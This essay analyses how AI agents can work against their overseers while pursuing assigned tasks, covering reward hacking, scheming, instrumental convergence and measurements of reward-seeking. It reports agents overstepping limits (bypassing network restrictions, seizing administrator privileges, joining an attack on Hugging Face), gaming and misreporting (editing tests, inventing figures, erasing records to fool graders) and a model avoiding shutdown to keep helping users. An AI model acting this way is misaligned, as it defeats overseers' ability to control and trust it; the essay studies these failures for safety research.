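# How AI systems can act against their overseers while pursuing the goals they were given

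## The objection, the reply and the basic terms

Companies now use AI systems to carry out whole tasks, such as repairing software or handling a customer's booking, under rules about how they may do the work and with only occasional checks by a person. Researchers in AI safety have long asked how such a system might work against the people who oversee it. Many of their answers begin with a system that has acquired goals in conflict with the ones its developers intended. Researchers call such a system misaligned, and they call the effort to prevent misalignment "alignment". A capable system working hard at a legitimate task might also get around a rule simply because the rule keeps it from finishing.

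Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that includes a simulated airline service desk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* describes a case in which a customer with a Basic Economy ticket wanted to change a flight, which the airline's policy forbade. The benchmark's expected answer was a refusal. But the model found that the policy allowed cabin upgrades on every reservation, so it worked out that the customer could upgrade the ticket and then change the flight under the rules of the new class. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called this "insightful (and legitimate)". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded in *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* by asking whom the model was aligned to. The customer gained, but nobody would call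 the model an enemy of the airline, which may or may not have minded, since it would have sold an upgrade.

### How developers train these systems

The model behind such a system is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, most of it by people. The network learns grammar, facts and much about how people behave, including how they cheat and why they disapprove of cheating. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the safety report for a later model, the aim of this stage is to make the assistant behave in line with a written statement of values, which the company calls Claude's constitution.

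Much post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model's behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. A grader can be a program that runs tests on computer code, another model that reads the answer, or a person who picks the better of two replies. The grader can score only what it can observe, and its designers may not have thought of every way to earn a good score.

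An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or an airline's booking system. It works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. Most current agents write out reasoning before they act or answer, text that researchers call the chain of thought. Developers search it for signs of misbehaviour, and it is valuable but imperfect evidence. In its review of Claude Opus 5's training, Anthropic found cases where the model gave a different answer from the one it had settled on internally.

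The intended goal of a task is what the people who set it want done, including the limits they would insist on if asked. They convey this goal through a specification, which can be an instruction, a reward or a test. Specification gaming means satisfying the specification in a way that defeats the intended goal. When the gaming earns reward or a passing score, researchers call it reward hacking. *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a write-up of a controlled coding experiment, concerns a simple case in which an agent alters the tests so that they pass and leaves the problem unsolved.

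Scheming is a much more demanding notion, in which a system hides its aims from its overseers as part of a plan to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that understands the process that trains it and aims for high reward in training specifically to get power for itself or other AIs afterwards. Such a model must care about what happens after the training episode ends and judge that good behaviour now will help it gain power later. In 2023 Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than people. He also stressed that models that don't meet the definition can still deceive. For example, a model that cares only about reward in the present episode may fake good intentions to get it.

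Some writers use "scheming" more loosely. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a study of a Google model, defines it as any secret pursuit of goals that conflict with the developers' intentions. An agent that quietly breaks a rule to finish a job might count as scheming under that definition, but it would not under Carlsmith's.

### The objection

Security engineers assume that an intelligent opponent is looking for a flaw in their design and will use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has urged alignment researchers to think the same way. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* reasons that a system smarter than its designers may find clever ways to optimise whatever it is optimising that they did not foresee, and that designing for this is difficult in a similar way to designing against an attacker.

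Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued against this at length in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope took the danger seriously, putting the chance of doom at around 5%, but he argued that training contains no opponent. In security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But an alignment technique that yields a model with acceptable values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, will not change its tendencies to defeat the technique the next time.

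Pope allows for two sorts of adversary. The first is users who write prompts designed to make a model misbehave. The hostile effort then comes from the users, and ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards situations in which it can break its own rules. The second is a catastrophically misaligned AI, but it would exist only after alignment had failed, and the possibility of it does not make the work of preventing it adversarial. Treating a trained model as an opponent therefore assumes that it is one, which is what has to be shown.

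He adds that a system need not want what its training optimised. GPT models predict text extremely well, but on his account they have no desire to do so. Similarly, water settles at the lowest level it can reach but doesn't dig out a lake bed to get lower.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, gives a more recent version of this picture. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of crashes and patch small problems as they find them. The comparison holds as long as AI faults are like metal fatigue, which does not move to the part of the wing that inspectors check least often.

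The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes a rule against ever facing a superhuman adversary, and Pope likewise wants methods that do not create hostile intelligences. They disagree about how easily training could produce a hostile system, and about whether security thinking applies only to hostile systems.

### The reply

*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* gives one short answer to the sceptic. Every safety measure rests on assumptions, such as that the training data contain only good examples or that testing will catch any bad habit that slips through, and some of these may be false. The better a system becomes at working out what is true, the more likely it is to discover which are false, and its overseers would then be safer with a weaker system. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* makes the same argument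 and calls the situation adversarial for that reason.

This gives a useful test, because it leaves motives out: a situation is adversarial if the overseers would be better off with a less capable system. As an argument it stops too early. A cleaner may know that the office safe is unlocked and never open it. Knowledge of a gap in a safeguard does harm only when the system also has some reason to go through the gap. A fuller reply finds that reason in the task:

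1. Developers select systems for completing tasks.
2. Constraints (limits on how a system may do a task) and oversight (people or programs that check, correct or stop it) sometimes stand between the system and completion.
3. A more capable system finds more ways round them.
4. Some of those ways work by misleading people.
5. So adversarial behaviour can appear in a system that has no adversarial goal.

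Adversarial behaviour here means behaviour that defeats a constraint or check that overseers rely on. An adversarial goal is a goal of harming, deceiving or overpowering them. The conclusion is only that an AI system can behave adversarially without having an adversarial goal. Separate evidence is needed to establish how often this happens and how serious it gets.

### What each premise needs as evidence

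Few would dispute that developers select for completed tasks, since they reward success on graded tasks. It is less clear what this selection produces in the model. It could be a general persistence that carries over to new problems, or a set of habits that fit the training tasks and little else. Pope's remark about water is relevant here. A researcher could tell the two apart by blocking the usual route to a result and observing whether the system reports failure or looks for another route. Developers also reward honesty and obedience to rules, so the premise holds only if completion carries substantial weight relative to them. Whether a trained system pursues the intended goal, the score or something else is a separate question.

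Tasks in which a rule gets in the way, as at the airline desk, are easy to find, but the evidence also has to show that the system treats the rule as an obstacle and hasn't just misread it or lost track of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this is difficult to establish. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing a model that can work alone for very long periods, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task's public instructions said to submit results to a public code repository. The model spent about an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access, then submitted its results to the repository. The two instructions conflicted, and the model followed the wrong one. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to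 remember improved their conduct. Forgetting might explain why the model disregarded the word "only", but it doesn't explain why the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions.

The right evidence for the claim about capability is a comparison of weaker and stronger models on the same task under the same constraint. OpenAI's account includes a small comparison of this kind, in which earlier models failed to get past the restrictions and gave up on that part of the job. The newer model differed in persistence as well as skill, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. Capability might also help the overseers, since a better model should have a better grasp of what people want. Claude Opus 5 is substantially stronger than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it scored better in Anthropic's automated tests of alignment and behaved less recklessly, but it ignored explicit constraints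 about as often. A model can evidently find more ways round a rule without using them more often, and the reply holds only if models use at least some of them.

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a very minor example of an AI misleading people. An agent that handled currency conversions had to use a separate calculation tool instead of doing arithmetic itself. In some runs the tool returned no number, but the agent still gave the user a complete breakdown of fees and totals, with figures that no tool had supplied. The answer looked just as it would have if the agent had followed the rule. The figures may well have been right, but anyone relying on the rule would have had a false belief about where they came from. A single misleading answer could just be a mistake, so to support the premise, researchers would have to show that such answers persist because the false belief brings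 some advantage, such as a higher score from graders than an honest admission that the tool had failed.

The conclusion is the hardest to support with evidence, because it concerns the absence of a goal. The evidence would be a system that stops behaving adversarially when the obstacle is removed, and that passes up chances to gain power or do harm when these would not help with the task. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company provides some support. It caught occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to get into a service illegitimately. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after an accidental logout. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that they served the user's task and no independent goal. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and could judge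 only what the monitoring caught. The motive can be just as ordinary in more serious cases. *Hugging Face Incident Report* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that joined an attack on another company while recognising that it lay outside their assigned tasks.

An objector can answer that all these systems were already misaligned. Mowshowitz takes roughly that view of OpenAI's incidents in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), where he calls circumventing restrictions in this way the most classic alignment failure of all. The label is fair, but if any willingness to break a constraint counts as misalignment, the claim that only misaligned systems act as adversaries is true by definition and no longer reassuring. A system can be misaligned in this sense without having a hostile aim, so a test for hostile aims can miss the misalignment.

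### Why the answer matters

Suppose a developer tests a model for hidden goals and finds none. If the objection is right, the remaining faults are ordinary defects that engineers can patch as they appear, and a technique that works 99% of the time is nearly enough. If the reply is right, the model may still get around an access limit, tamper with a test or misreport how it did its work. This would be most likely when the task is hard and the permitted methods aren't enough to complete it. Pope's 99% would then be less reassuring, because a system that keeps trying different ways to finish a task will tend to reach the 1% of cases where the technique fails.

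The two views also recommend different tests. OpenAI had evaluated its long-running model before giving staff access, but those evaluations missed behaviour that appeared later. The company noticed it during limited, monitored use and paused access. It then built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, since each step could look acceptable on its own. These are the kind of precautions one takes against an opponent, though by OpenAI's account the model's fault was that it pursued the user's goal too persistently.

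A system that persists in this way breaks a rule only to finish a job, so it loses its reason to break the rule once it has an acceptable way to finish or to report that it cannot. Providing these options would not stop a schemer, which would use them whenever overseers were watching and keep its plan.

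## What it means to pursue the intended goal

When an agent bypasses an access limit to finish a spreadsheet, we can't tell from that act alone what goal it was pursuing. At least four kinds of system might do it. An outcome-driven system pursues the result the user wanted, a correct spreadsheet, and neglects the limits on how to get it. A literal-minded system follows the instruction as written, so if the instruction doesn't mention network access, the system sees no rule to break. A score-seeking system does whatever it expects the grader to reward, and the spreadsheet matters to it only because the grader will look at it. A scheming system has a longer-term goal of its own and does the job well so that its overseers will keep trusting it.

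Words like "pursues" are shorthand for a pattern in behaviour. Redwood Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, uses "motivation" this way in *The behavioral selection model*. Calling a model a reward-seeker helps predict its decisions without claiming anything about the mechanisms that produce them. The four descriptions are therefore worth separating only where they lead to different predictions.

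| System | The permitted means cannot complete the task | No grader is present | The user clarifies the rule | Whom it conceals things from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-driven | Tries forbidden means that would produce the real result, and has little reason to fake one | Works as before | Stops if it had misjudged what the user minds, carries on if it gives the limit too little weight | Anyone who would stop the work or undo it |
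| Literal-minded | Looks for a reading of the words that it can satisfy, or reports that there is none | Works as before | Follows the new wording, including any gap in it | Nobody |
| Score-seeking | Produces whatever will pass, real or fake | Uncertain: may act as if a grader were there, or neglect work that is hard to check | Complies if it expects the grader to apply the rule | The grader, and people so far as they affect the score |
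| Scheming | Does what best preserves its overseers' trust, which may mean admitting failure | Looks for chances to advance its own goal, if it is confident that nobody is watching | Complies while that serves the plan | Its overseers, above all about its aims |

An impossible task is the best way to distinguish an outcome-driven system from a score-seeker. If a system is asked for last quarter's sales figures and can't get them, a score-seeker will invent them if it expects the grader not to notice. An outcome-driven system has no reason to do this, because invented figures are useless to the person who needs the real ones.

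Removing the grader is a limited test of whether a system pursues the intended goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats it as an open question what a reward-seeker does when it doesn't think reward is involved, and considers it quite plausible that the system would carry on as if it were still in training. Poor work where nobody checks also has innocent explanations. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* mentions that a model may lack the skill, because training gave it little feedback on work that is hard to check, or may not try very hard on such work.

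A user can easily clarify the rule, for example by adding that the agent must stay offline even if the spreadsheet remains unfinished. If the agent still goes online, neither literal-mindedness nor ignorance of the user's wishes can explain its behavior. If it stops, we can conclude less, because an agent seeking a high score might also stop if it took the new sentence as a hint about the grading.

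Real systems may also combine these motives. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model sorted other models' reasoning by motive. One category was "benign scheming", in which a model avoids being shut down so that it can keep helping users. A model that the researchers had given certain traits obeyed company policy mostly for this reason when monitored, and never obeyed when unmonitored. A comparison model obeyed when monitored mostly in order to follow the policy, and still obeyed in some unmonitored runs. The model with the added traits combined an outcome-driven system's concern for users with a schemer's sensitivity to being watched.

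### Two episodes from training

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The report also describes things agents did earlier, during training.

On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet, and the task referred to several files on Google Drive. The agent could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet by compromising one of the few tools it had, an internal service that supplied software packages.

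The outcome-driven description fits this best, because the agent tried to get the files, which it wouldn't have needed if it only wanted a plausible-looking spreadsheet. But a score-seeker would also have wanted the files if it expected the grader to compare its entries with the right ones. The agent may also have been literal-minded if nobody had told it in words to stay offline, since a blocked connection is not an instruction. Inventing entries after the failed attempt would suggest score-seeking, while reporting that it couldn't reach the files would suggest that it cared about the result. It would also help to know whether an explicit instruction not to use the internet would have stopped it.

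Another agent was told to publish a post on a locally run social media site so that, after saving, the post's "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser ran with administrator privileges. It used these to take control of the machine and change the time, and it received a positive reward.

This episode cannot show whether the agent was literal-minded, outcome-driven or score-seeking, because the instruction's wording, the desired outcome and any sensible check on the result all favor the same action. The agent produced exactly the reading that the instruction demanded, and the instruction, as OpenAI quotes it, put no limit on the means. It is also hard to think what anyone would want from a timestamp beyond the right time. The reward could have strengthened any of the three tendencies, and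 OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model.

The intended goal is also uncertain here. If the task's designers had forgotten to provide a way to set the time, they would presumably have wanted the agent to report the omission. OpenAI classes the agent's conduct as out of scope. But in discussing cheating generally, it also says that developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training.

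Neither episode shows signs of scheming, although a schemer in training might have done the same to get the reward. The targets of the models' deception are better evidence. OpenAI's wider review found that models which had cheated sometimes tried to erase or alter their records. They were open about this in their chain of thought, and they were trying to deceive automated graders, with little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also aimed to deceive automated graders, judging by their stated reasoning. One would expect score-seekers to behave this way, but this is weaker evidence that no schemer was present, because a schemer would have reason to keep its plans out of any text that people might read.

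### Whether breaking a limit is already misalignment

The intended goal includes its limits, so an agent that breaks one of them is misaligned, however hard it works at the rest. The reply to Pope therefore describes only misaligned systems, which he allowed for from the start. This reasoning is valid, and developers also use "misaligned" in this way. OpenAI, for example, calls the conduct of its agents in the Hugging Face incident misaligned.

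An agent can care about the same things as its user and still be misaligned, because it gives one of them the wrong weight. Suppose a finished report is worth 10 to a user, and breaking an access rule to finish it would do harm that the user counts as 15. The user would want the agent to stop. An agent that also values the report at 10 but counts the harm as only 5 will go ahead. Both want the report and dislike the breach, but the agent gives the breach too little weight. When an equally good permitted route exists, the agent takes it, as a perfectly aligned agent would, so ordinary tasks will not expose the error.

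Tests that look for an alien goal may also miss an agent that pursues its intended goal but gives one consideration the wrong weight. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training inside a sealed environment, and watch what it does. A system that cares only about its current reward should, in theory, set the reward to its maximum. An agent whose goal is to finish a report has no use for the offer, even if it weighs one consideration wrongly, because nothing in the sealed environment would help it finish. A schemer might also decline, since misbehaving there could prevent its deployment.

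Much of the dispute is therefore about wording. Redwood Research calls both sorts of system "misaligned" but considers a different distinction more important, between a "classic schemer", an intelligent adversary whose aims require control of the whole world's resources, and "fitness-seekers", which mainly want to do well in training and evaluation. It considers fitness-seekers safer in several ways, partly because developers could often give them what they want without giving up much, but still expects them to be very dangerous once they are far more capable than people. Someone who accepts this view can call both schemers and fitness-seekers misaligned and still want different defences against each.

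The factual part of the dispute is whether training can correct a wrong weight. A wrong weight sounds like an ordinary defect that engineers can fix by finding the tasks where it shows and training the model on them. That is a reasonable hope for an outcome-driven system. For a score-seeker, the same training may only supply better information about what graders check, and its conduct could improve only where it predicts a check. Pope's side is therefore stronger if present models are mostly outcome-driven than if they are mostly score-seeking, and researchers have begun to measure which they are.

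### Measuring score-seeking

A competent score-seeker is difficult to spot because a good grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) tried to separate seeking a high score from pursuing the intended goal by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is slightly broader than score-seeking, because the "grader" can be a monitor that watches a model in use, and the definition includes models that please the grader only to protect some other aim, such as schemers.

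One way to test for reward-seeking is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. When the researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for an odd number, and a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model chose an even number. Prompts like this can detect reward-seeking, but they proved unreliable for comparing versions of a model. A model may recognise the stated conflict as a test and give the answer it predicts the testers want.

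The researchers therefore instilled the belief through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. The styles were matters of taste, for example whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The documents described only what each party preferred, because examples of models complying would have invited imitation. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The basic measure is a difference between two rates:

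grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer them)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. The method needs two parties in conflict because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may infer that users share it and adopt the style to please users. An earlier version, which described one party at a time, failed for this reason.

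To check the method, the researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training of that copy and to the original model already leaning towards the grader.

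The researchers then tested saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On questions of coding style, these versions often sided with the grader against users or developers, and later versions did so more than earlier ones. Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. An agent needed a certain editing tool to finish a programming task, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse.

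| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A purely outcome-driven agent would have used the tool in both conditions, since the task required it in both. An agent that put its developers' wishes first would have kept the promise when the leadership demanded honesty and broken it when the leadership wanted completion. The late version mostly did the opposite, following the grader in both conditions. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. But the late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which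 suggests that its good conduct depended on what it thought would earn reward.

Redwood Research also supplied two models that had learned, during training on coding tasks, to edit the tests meant to check their work. On short programming tasks, the average grader gap for its version of gpt-oss-120b was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For its version of Kimi K2.5, another model with public weights, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss-120b result in particular suggests something more general than a habit of editing them.

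The versions of o3 tested had received no safety training, so these results do not show how the released o3 behaves. They also come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The extra training may have changed the models in unintended ways, although the researchers' checks against models with known preferences make this less of a worry. If the method found no gap in a new model, that might only mean the documents had not worked.

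Chains of thought provide some independent evidence. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic that monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Such awareness does not establish a tendency to serve the grader, since a model can detect that it is being graded and still aim to help the user.

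None of these measurements shows whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a step towards something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that this is hard to find out because the model's reasoning could support nearly any interpretation. Almost any exchange that touched on reward led the model to speculate at length about what the environment was really for, including what the environment's makers would want the model to think they wanted. Højmark and colleagues point out that the two motives should lead to different behaviour once graders can no longer affect anything the model cares about, because a model that was pleasing them as a step towards something else would then have no reason to continue.

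## Why a capable planner may treat rules and oversight as obstacles

An outcome-driven agent works towards the finished spreadsheet and a score-seeker works towards the score, but either one fails if someone stops it halfway through the job. Both therefore have an instrumental reason to keep going, meaning a reason that comes from some other goal, even if they don't care about their own survival.

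### Reasons that many goals share

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. His usual example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. It has similar reasons to gather resources, copy itself and stop people from changing its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be "present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

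Omohundro applied the same reasoning to constraints in a 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that if designers put barriers around a system's code to stop it from modifying itself, the system will treat them as problems to solve whenever a modification would serve its goals. If the designers instead gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it could build other agents to do the improved computations, or add a new layer of software on top of its code and modify that.

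In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. His thesis is that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (goals an agent pursues for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but few people would call that a drive. He also noted that these aims are not always useful. Self-preservation matters to an agent whose goal extends into the future, but a program that can easily copy itself may have little use for any particular copy. The drawbacks of acquiring extra resources may also outweigh the benefits.

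Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about how consistent such agents would be. Omohundro argued that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and that others can exploit such preferences for money. He concluded that a system that can modify itself should remove them. Bostrom answered that an agent loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. Bostrom's more modest view is enough here, because an agent can be inconsistent in many ways and still work out that a blocked connection is keeping it from a file.

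### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Bostrom's "wide range" of goals is vague, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make it precise. They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals:

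POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the current state s, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. E is an average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets just for being in s, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

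The proof works by swapping rewards between states. An agent that can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future will choose the state with the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the optimal policy avoids it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when several such states are available, then for any one of them, most rearrangements of any reward function make it optimal to settle in a different one. In Pac-Man, if a ghost is about to kill the player on the left, going right is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

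The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and the result about shutdown also assumes that the agent weighs the distant future as heavily as the present. The claim about "most" reward functions counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose a good reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also show that an action leading to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment with random rewards, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

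In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that Bostrom urges humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. Gallow considers Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Any prediction about Sia's means depends on how we weigh the many things it might want, and the detour example shows that even a simple way of weighing them doesn't always favour the more powerful position.

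This is a serious difficulty for forecasts about unknown superintelligences, but it matters less for an agent at work, because its developers know the task, the rule and roughly what the rule prevents. We can then compare two routes to one goal instead of averaging over every possible goal.

### Comparing a permitted and a forbidden route

Suppose an agent values completing a task at 1 and failing at 0. The permitted route succeeds with probability q. The forbidden route succeeds with probability b, but overseers catch the agent with probability d, which costs it c whether or not the attempt succeeds. An agent that maximises expected value breaks the rule if

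b − dc > q

The table applies this to two agents, both with c = 0.4. The less skilled agent has b = 0.7 and d = 0.5, and the more skilled one has b = 0.95 and d = 0.2.

| Agent and task | Value of permitted route (q) | Value of forbidden route (b − dc) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled, feasible task | 0.6 | 0.5 | Complies |
| Less skilled, impossible task | 0 | 0.5 | Breaks the rule |
| More skilled, feasible task | 0.6 | 0.87 | Breaks the rule |
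| More skilled, impossible task | 0 | 0.87 | Breaks the rule |

The agents have the same goal in all four cases, and the formula has no term for hostility. The less skilled agent complies on the feasible task only because the forbidden route has a lower expected value for it, so its compliance there is weak evidence of what a more skilled agent would do.

But greater skill should also help with permitted work. If the more skilled agent's chance of succeeding by the permitted route rose to 0.9, it would comply again. More capable systems may therefore break fewer rules on ordinary tasks, if their permitted methods improve enough. When a task is impossible by permitted means, greater skill can only help with the forbidden route.

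Overseers could try to deter the agent with a larger penalty. On the impossible task, the less skilled agent complies once the penalty c exceeds 1.4, but the more skilled agent complies only above 4.75, mainly because it expects to escape detection so often. Raising the penalty without improving detection can also give the agent more reason to hide what it does. When c is 0.4, reducing the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.2 is worth 0.12 to the agent, but when c is 1.4 the same reduction is worth 0.42.

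An internal cost avoids this problem. Let K be a cost that the agent itself attaches to breaking the rule, whether or not anyone finds out. It now breaks the rule only if

b − dc − K > q

For the more skilled agent, a K above 0.27 restores compliance on the feasible task, and a K above 0.87 restores it on the impossible one. Training might give the agent such a K, or the agent might acquire it from the human writing it learned from. The K required also rises with how much the agent values the task. If completion were worth 5 instead of 1, the more skilled agent would need a K above 1.67 even on the feasible task. A person who would not forge a signature for any job, however important the client, has a K larger than the value of any job.

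The disagreement with Pope is about how large K is and which actions it covers. Someone who expects training to instil a large K that covers the right actions can accept the whole calculation and still expect compliance.

### Whether small tasks give large reasons

An agent with a bounded task may still have a reason to acquire resources and resist its overseers. The reason can be hard to see, because most work is bounded and an agent that books a flight has no obvious use for more computers or for surviving after the booking. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

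This example has limited force because it assumes that checking carries no penalty. Even a small penalty for each check would soon outweigh the benefit, and developers can penalize agents for using time and computing. An agent with a bounded task and modest penalties has only a weak reason to seek unlimited resources or to resist shutdown once it has finished.

A bounded task can still give the agent a reason to resist being shut down halfway through, a possibility researchers have tested. The tasks in the table are also bounded, since the agent can never gain more than 1, and it still breaks the rule in three of the four cases. The limit on the gain does limit the downsides the agent will accept in order to break a rule. That is reassuring if the agent correctly counts the harm it does to others, but less so if it gives that harm too little weight. OpenAI's long-running model, for example,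 spent an hour getting past restrictions just to submit some results.

### When the cost misses the next option

Even a very large K has no effect on the value of an action it doesn't cover. Suppose the more skilled agent applies a K of 1 to its forbidden route, which lowers that route's value from 0.87 to −0.13. The agent doesn't apply K to a slightly different route, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and carries the same risk and penalty. This second route has a value of 0.82, so the agent prefers it to the permitted route, which has a value of 0.6, and would still prefer it if K were ten times larger.

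Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy", and the Arbital page of that name illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. It begins by telling jokes and taking out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for doing that. The AI turns to cocaine, and when the programmers forbid all other known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. They then forbid it to administer drugs by force, so it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying people to do it, and finally running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After another penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well, until it becomes capable enough to consider altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

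The airline agent's cabin upgrade was a similar move, though a small and possibly welcome one. Similarly, when a law forbids a profitable practice, businesses often switch to the closest practice that the wording still allows.

Arbital gives three conditions for the problem. First, the system must search for actions that meet some criterion, so that when one action is blocked, the search may find a similar one that also meets it. Second, the domain must be too rich for the designers to describe every relevant alternative. In noughts and crosses, they could forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose, but they cannot check every way to influence a person. Third, the system must lack a full understanding of what the designers value. If it had one, they could rule out every bad option by telling it to avoid anything of low value. On this view, examples of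 bad conduct are a poor substitute because they are unlikely to cover every way an option can be bad.

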